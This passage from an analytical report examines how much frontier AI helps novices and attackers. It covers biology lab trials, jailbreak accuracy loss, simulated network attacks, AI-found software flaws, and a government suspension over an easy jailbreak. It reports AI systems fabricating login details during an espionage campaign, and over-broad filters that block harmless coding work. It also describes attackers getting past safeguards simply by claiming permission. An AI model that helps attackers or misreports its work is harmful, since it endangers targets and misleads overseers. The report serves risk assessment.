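| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that people who call tacit knowledge a barrier to biological weapons treat every skill on this list as equally difficult, even though a beginner can learn the easier ones in weeks. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international bioengineering competition. But most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, so we can infer little from these numbers about how quickly someone would learn alone.

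### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Everyone worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

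The tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a low-risk virus that can't replicate on its own. Participants received goals without protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The success rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

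| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all the core tasks. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 6.5% to 5.3%. So the result is not evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

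The trial doesn't show that AI was useless either. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). At the top of the range for the core tasks, AI would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 15.5%. A fivefold effect looks very unlikely, but a doubling remains possible. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

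The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

AI made a clearer difference to how far people got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. This progress could matter a lot to an attacker who can keep working after eight weeks, but one who gives up before finishing will not have made a virus.

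These results also give a rough estimate of the hours of effort per completion. The 76 people in the internet group each had 156 hours of laboratory time available, for a total of 11,856 hours, or about 2,400 for each person who finished the core tasks. The AI group had about 3,000 hours per finisher. No finisher used more than 156 hours, so counting only the finishers' time would leave out about 94% of the available hours.

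Experts had expected the novices to do much better. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while people with a strong record in forecasting predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, although with so few of them the gap could be partly chance. The gap is still a reason for caution when an expert describes the remaining work as easy.

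### What the trial removed and withheld

A real attacker would have to do a lot that the participants didn't. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory, the materials and ready-made pieces of DNA. The work was legal, so participants didn't have to hide it or explain a suspicious order. They also didn't have to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers simplified the DNA assembly and supplied the parts for the virus task, so participants didn't have to carry their own results from one stage to the next. Active Site notes that the virus used is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore success rates for part of the work under favourable conditions, not the chance that a novice could make a dangerous virus.

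Both groups had most of these advantages, so the comparison between them is fair for the work they did. It does not measure whether AI would help with tasks left out of the trial, such as finding suppliers or setting up a laboratory.

In other ways, the participants had fewer advantages than a determined attacker might. The 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work. Participants couldn't study at home, email an expert or post a question on a forum. They received hourly pay and a bonus, which may motivate people less than an attacker's own aims would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a model can comment on a photograph of a failed experiment. GPT-5 became available only after more than two-thirds of the sessions were over.

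The trial provides little evidence that more practice with AI would have helped. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were people who uploaded more images. These comparisons weren't randomised, though, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

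### Why AI helped so much more on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio in which accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, all on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but this is a ratio of odds. Accuracy of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The share of correct answers was therefore roughly three and a half times as high with AI.

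Novices scored 5.1% on a virology troubleshooting test without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts who had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question scored 22.2%. But novices using AI often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. A model's own score can therefore leave out the effort a user must put into learning when to trust it.

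*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In the digital study, the answer was the finished product and participants could copy it from the model, whereas laboratory participants still had to make something that worked.

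AI also helped less when people already had the information they needed. In one of the eight problem sets, every participant received the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with it scored 53.4%, not a significant difference. This is only weak evidence that AI mainly helped people find information in the other sets, because some of the models refused to help with this set and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

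Poor manual skill can't be the whole explanation, however. Suppose AI tripled the share of people with a workable plan, and one in ten people with such a plan could carry it out. Successes would be rare in both groups, but the AI group would still have three times as many. Nothing close to that difference appeared in the laboratory, so either the internet group found workable plans too, or the AI group's plans were often wrong.

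### When the advice is wrong

A later look at the participants' notebooks suggests many of their plans were wrong. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

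But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked which pieces people used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, a large part of what looked like a lack of hand skill was a planning problem that a better model could have solved.

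Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The mid-2025 models were also much worse at handling badly written questions. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models might therefore find more uplift, but nobody seems to have published one yet.

Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria, and the other three agents did worse. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, which may not always have been the only good choice, and each agent tried each task only once.

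Bad advice also caused trouble at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on a small trial there, reports that a model used in an early version of the set-up, which could take in video and sound, kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to a different model for the trial itself, in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein over three days.

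On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. After everyone was allowed a second attempt, the AI group was ahead by only one person. Anthropic's laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift, according to the comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Eight people are too few to rule out even a large effect.

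### The jailbreak tax

The participants in the Massachusetts trial used models without safety filters. An attacker who has to jailbreak a model may get worse answers from it, and checking or correcting them takes extra effort that an attack success rate doesn't include. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure the loss as

(accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without a jailbreak.

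If a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly and only 60% after a jailbreak, the tax is one-third.

Answers to dangerous questions are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then used eight known jailbreaks to get past the refusals. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others that were about as good at getting the model to answer cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%. Two attacks with the same success rate can therefore leave an attacker with very different amounts of work.

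Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack tested reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

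Even a small tax can add up over a long project. Suppose a novice needs ten correct pieces of advice in a row and can't spot mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time gives ten correct answers 35% of the time. With a 7.7% tax this falls to 16%, and with a 33.1% tax to less than 1%. Real users would notice some mistakes when an experiment failed, but each failure would use up time and materials. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, Zhu and colleagues used some of the same jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 and found an average loss of 40%.

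The 7.7% may also be too low for a typical attacker. For each jailbreak and set of questions, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the one with the highest score, which they could do because they had the correct answers. Someone with a real dangerous question doesn't have those, and would have to guess which way of asking worked best or test the answers in practice.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less useful. Their results support this advice well for strong models and factual questions. An older estimate of completion effort based on a weak jailbroken model's garbled answers would now be too high.

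### Novices or experts

Many people who have attempted biological attacks had scientific training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to an army biodefence researcher. Critics of novice trials argue that trained people matter more than novices because they need less help to finish the work and know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. If the critics are right, AI will help experts to a dangerous degree well before it helps novices that much, and evaluators who wait for novices to succeed in a trial will recognise the danger too late.

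There is some evidence that AI helps experts more than novices. *LabBench* found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that an agent had the knowledge it needed. An expert is much more likely than a novice to be able to supply that hint. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a DNA assembly protocol 79 times as efficient. That figure doesn't measure how much AI helps people, but such an improvement is most useful to someone who can already carry out the protocol. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI could help experts work in neighbouring fields, where they have the general skills but lack particular knowledge.

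Results from written exercises with experts have changed as models have improved. Anthropic's 2024 trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3. In the company's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders judged that even the best plans were not fully viable. There seems to be no published trial of how much AI helps experts in a laboratory.

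The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, a country of 300 million people would have 300 of them, while a group of 200,000 biologists would have 0.2 on average. An expert would then need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risks.

Whether that is plausible depends on how close to zero a novice's chances are. Suppose experts succeed one time in ten. Novices are then the bigger danger if they succeed one time in a thousand, but not if they succeed one time in 100,000. The trial left out too much of the real work to show which case is right. People with training may also be more or less likely than others to want to cause harm, and there have been too few attacks to measure this.

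Researchers chose novices partly because they are easier to study. Randomly splitting 153 beginners gives two similar groups, whereas experts may have anywhere from three to twenty years of experience in different specialities. Researchers could instead have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results. Until someone does this in a laboratory, the low success rates among novices offer little reassurance about experts.

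### Running the next trial

The evaluation group METR helped run the Massachusetts trial, and one of its researchers drew five lessons from it. METR (2026) warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because users take time to learn and other developers take months to build useful tools around a model. METR also expects trials with experts to be substantially harder, partly because there is no agreed way to score success in new research. It wants pilot studies to start now.

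Timing is also a problem because AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether cheaper tests of each new model still predict how much it helps people. METR acknowledges that this wouldn't work for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models.

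The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of two well-known sets of biology questions at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Sets of questions are cheap to reuse on every new model, but METR points out that models now beat experts on most of them within months. It considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year.

After seeing the results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts could easily be too low if bad advice was as large an obstacle as the notebooks suggest, since models' advice can improve much faster than novices' manual skills. METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to build, and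 a company that started only after a trial found large uplift would have a dangerous model in use while it built them.

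## What cheap AI cyberattacks leave out of the price

A model can run hacking commands itself, whereas a person still has to carry out its advice by hand in a biology laboratory. Much of the completion effort in hacking therefore becomes a computing cost, which lets researchers calculate the price of a whole simulated attack. But a real attacker may have to pay for things that the simulation provided for free.

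### A hardened network for $168

Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI has built, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. A model solves it by gaining administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

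GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so the $168 figure doesn't leave out the cost of any failed ones. Twelve successes don't rule out occasional failures, but a model that failed more than about 22% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Even at a 22% failure rate, the cost per success would rise only to about $215.

News reports often led with a smaller number. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) opens with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and gives the median later. An attacker can't choose to get the fastest run. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't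 show how long human attackers would take. The $168 also doesn't show how much the models would help a human attacker, which AISI didn't measure.

### What AISI switched off or supplied

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the price doesn't include getting past them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get each answer. The extra tokens would probably cost little, since refusals are short, but each refused request would give OpenAI another chance to notice the account. OpenAI offers a version of Astra that refuses less, but Thesis9 reports that only approved security users can get it.

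The network also had automated protection but no security team to watch for an intruder or respond to one. Exercises by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, show how much this can matter. Its human red teams gained high-level control at two critical infrastructure organisations, and The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one detected the initial intrusion. Defenders at that organisation isolated all three compromised computers within 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. That is about 2% of the time GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took.

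The defenders' quick response forced CISA's red team to abandon its original route. The exercise then resumed on the assumption that an attacker had already got in, and the red team still found ways to reach privileged systems. At the other organisation, nobody noticed the intrusion. A test without defenders is therefore unrealistic for some organisations and fairly accurate for others.

A network setup error also let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as if they already had a foothold. A real attacker would have to gain that foothold or buy it from someone else. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version, which should give one price for breaking in and another for the rest of the attack.

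Several smaller conditions also affected the difficulty. AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

An outside test found that GPT-6 Astra had improved more at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success on vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI's network was also hardened, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so both results can be right.

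Even good defenders might add little to an attacker's computing costs. If they stopped half of all attacks, the cost of running the model would double to $336 per successful attack, which almost any criminal could afford. The blocked attacks would hurt the attacker more by exposing accounts and equipment and warning the target.

### What the result does establish

Despite these conditions, the result is strong evidence that the models can attack a well-protected network on their own. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no weak route for the models to find, and people gave them only a goal. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its simulations before. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical".

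Progress has also been fast. No model had completed The Last Ones, an easier AISI simulation, until April 2026. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

The $168 figure may also overstate the cost for some attackers. Zorz notes that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering it could improve the results. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

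### One run for $50 or a thousand for $20,000

AISI's price is unusually simple because every run succeeded. Searches for unknown flaws in real software fail far more often. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic ran its Mythos model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious flaw the model found had been there for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

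| What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| The run that found the most serious flaw | Under $50 |
| An average run | Under $20 |
| Each finding, if there were 40 | Under $500 |
| All thousand runs | Under $20,000 |

Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody knew before the search which run would find the flaw. An attacker would have to know in advance where to look to pay for that run alone, and so would have little need for the search.

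The right figure depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs this particular flaw can expect to pay roughly the whole $20,000, while one who would settle for any flaw can spread that cost across everything the search found. Carlini and colleagues report "several dozen" other findings, so the 40 in the table is a guess. They were also less serious, and an attacker might have no use for many of them.

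The full $20,000 is 400 times the cost of the successful run, but it is still cheap for a search of a system that experts had already examined for decades. At $100 an hour, it would pay for 200 hours of a security researcher's time, or five weeks of work.

Carlini and colleagues used simple software to run many copies of the model in parallel, point them at different files and have another copy check the reports. Access to the model was the bigger obstacle at the time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted the model to roughly 50 organisations, so most attackers couldn't have bought even one run.

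Checking the model's output can add a lot of human work, depending on the kind of flaw. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly because an existing tool can confirm them automatically. No equally reliable check exists for flaws in a program's logic. Anthropic also hired contractors to review reports before sending them to software makers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. An attacker could skip most of this review, because they don't need to confirm an attack's severity rating to use it.

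### When a hint replaces the search

Other researchers soon argued that much cheaper models could do the same work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* examines the best-known example, from the security company AISLE. AISLE's researchers found that cheaper models could recover much of the same analysis. In a follow-up, they used models such as GPT-5.4-nano to rediscover a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, but they did not claim to have done the same for the more complex OpenBSD flaw. When another company, Semgrep, recreated Mythos's conditions without giving hints, even leading models failed to find the flaws.

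A hint about where to look can replace nearly all the effort of finding a flaw. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and searching each one costs $20. Searching them all costs $20,000, while searching only the right file costs $20. The $20 search may still show that the model understands the flaw, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found the flaw for $20 without the hint.

Better software can replace some of the ability of a newer model, though. flyingpenguin's *Got Local?* reports that Niels Provos used older models to find previously unknown flaws for $30 to $150 per project, and that the models also rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. Provos had written the faulty OpenBSD code, which makes the rediscovery less surprising. Like FAR.AI's jailbreak prices, the price per project leaves out the cost of building the software.

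Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that an attacker also needs an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. AISLE didn't test whether the cheaper models could build one. Mythos was much better at building exploits than earlier models. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model did so twice in several hundred attempts.

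Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. The model chose 40 that looked promising and built working exploits for more than half. Its success rate is above 50% if the 60 rejected flaws are left out, and above 20% if they count as failures. The first figure is probably better for estimating cost, since rejecting a flaw costs far less than trying to exploit it.

Neither figure applies to harder targets. In several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working exploit. A price per successful exploit can't include this work, because it produced no successful exploits.

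Mythos also seems to have needed little human skill. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete working exploit by morning. They had Anthropic's model and computing power, and presumably expert colleagues nearby, but an attacker with the same access might need no more training.

### The people behind an "autonomous" campaign

Real attacks involve choosing targets, managing infrastructure and deciding what to do with stolen information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

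Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from gathering information to attacking, authorised the use of stolen login details and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the figures were two to six hours and five to 20 minutes.

People contributed about 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples, less than the 10% to 20% Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. They presumably did more at other stages, such as setting up each operation.

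Human labor can account for much of an AI cyberattack's cost even when people do little of the work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. If a campaign took 90 hours of AI work at that price and 10 hours of human work at $100 an hour, the AI would cost $990 and the people $1,000, so people would account for about half the cost while doing 10% of the work. The 2025 group used a different model, so its costs may have been quite different.

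The group had also built its own framework to coordinate several copies of Claude, connect them to hacking tools and track their progress over several days. The tools were mostly standard open-source programs, and Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially run similar attacks. That could be true if the framework spread or became easy to build. But the only group in the report was, in Anthropic's words, "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated", so the campaign doesn't show how well a less capable group would do.

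The attackers also had to check Claude's claims carefully, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work. Anthropic says this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The cost of one successful attack can be estimated as

*B*/*n* + (*A* + *M* + *H* + *V*)/*s*,

where *B* is the cost of building the software and *n* is the number of successful attacks that share it. For each attempt, *A* is the cost of starting access, *M* of the model, *H* of human direction and *V* of checking the output, and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed.

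Suppose a group spends $50,000 on software and attacks 30 organisations, succeeding against five. Each attempt costs $500 for access, $168 for the model, $500 for human direction and $300 for checking. Each success therefore costs about $18,800, of which $10,000 pays for software and about $8,800 pays for an average of six attempts. The model accounts for only about $1,000 of the total. If the same software were used in 1,000 successful intrusions, the cost per success would fall to about $8,900.

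Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for the real campaign, because the company's report omits how many people took part, how long they spent building the framework and what the operation cost. Security researchers including Kevin Beaumont also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other organisations can use to look for the same attacker.

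The missing detail also makes the 80% to 90% figure hard to check. Anthropic bases its conclusion partly on the speed of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. That speed is good evidence that software did most of the routine work, but much weaker evidence about who did the difficult parts, because one human decision may matter more than thousands of automated requests.

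### Months of preparation for the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November 2026, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

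The AI tool was Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps didn't need AI. If so, the attackers may have spent almost nothing on AI for the step that used the tool, and a price based on their AI use would be a poor measure of the effort behind the theft. One person working for four months at $100 an hour would cost about $69,000, and the real operation probably involved more people.

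But the preparation was cheap compared with the reward. Even $10 million would have been less than 0.2% of what the hackers stole. So even when an attack takes far more effort than a headline suggests, that effort might not deter attackers.

### What attackers' own logs show

The strongest evidence that safeguards add little to this effort comes from logs of what attackers typed into AI tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. In *“Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!”* (2026), Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, reported that claiming to have permission was usually enough to get the model to help, and that it found no sophisticated jailbreaks in the logs.

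Refusals often came too late or were easy to avoid. One model began to object to building a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after it had supplied a basic version. Another attacker switched from a model that refused to one without safeguards, which did the task. Many of these requests resemble the legitimate work of security professionals, so blocking everything suspicious would make the models much less useful to them. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos's Biasini was asked whether attackers will always find a way and said it was "really tough" to see a path forward.

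The same logs show plenty of effort after the model complied. One operator built a bulk email system whose messages failed a basic authentication check throughout the recorded period, and much of the AI's work went into fixing problems it had caused earlier. In another case, an AI-written program tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding one that worked. A third attacker had a list of 9,180 possible targets, and Talos recovered files with data from 54 of them, about one in 170.

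Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices produced working tools but couldn't improve them much. More advanced users did far better, including the makers of a toolkit that could run an intrusion from start to finish without human help. Its operators used it in several successful attacks, mainly in Southeast Asia.

These findings come from logs that attackers left behind on the computers running their AI tools. Talos, which recovered the logs, calls the collection "significant" but doesn't say how many logs it contains or what share of requests the models refused. Careless attackers are probably overrepresented, and professionals who delete their records may be missing. People who gave up after a refusal would also have left less to find, which could make safeguards look weaker than they are. Some of the users may have been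 legitimate researchers, since Talos often couldn't tell whether a user who claimed to have permission really had it.

The logs are therefore good evidence that some real attackers got past safeguards with almost no effort, but they can't show how often this happens. They also predate GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that solved Zero Energy for $168, so they don't show whether the same simple claims would work on it.

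## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Some of the attackers in Talos's logs got past a model's safeguards just by claiming to have permission. How dangerous such an easy bypass is depends on what the model then does for the attacker. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days over a jailbreak that took almost no effort. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the jailbreak had given anyone anything dangerous.

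### Eighteen days under export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

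The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

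The administration presented the controls as temporary. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

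Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* says a single filter aimed at Amazon's technique ended the standoff. Anthropic says the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

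### What the Amazon researchers had shown

During the suspension, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that she concluded the jailbreak was a very simple request and the behaviour it produced was ordinary defensive work. The code the researchers gave Fable 5 contained known vulnerabilities, and the researchers did some manual work to turn its output into test scripts. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in the report.

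About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They pointed out that several other models could review code in the same way, which fits Anthropic's tests. They also wrote that models of Mythos's class are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and building exploits. This second claim is harder to accept, since Anthropic says Mythos 5 does both more effectively than any other model.

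The administration's case depends on that difference. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because none of them passed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5 could produce the same output. Fable 5 had Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, and outside researchers had found a gap in them within about two days. A demonstration shows only the minimum a technique can unlock, and the next user might ask for more. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

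This worry is reasonable, but people with access to the model can test it by trying the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. The public evidence favours Anthropic's claim, although most of it comes from the company or a reviewer it chose.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". This made jailbreaks that take little effort and give attackers little extra help more likely, because someone can get past the filter into this margin without reaching anything dangerous. A cautious developer with a wide margin may therefore receive more reports of easy jailbreaks than a careless one, whose model would have answered the same requests without any jailbreak.

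Fixing an easy jailbreak can also do harm. Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this one, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but it acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers can't expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how much effort it takes to find one. Developers and governments therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks matter most.

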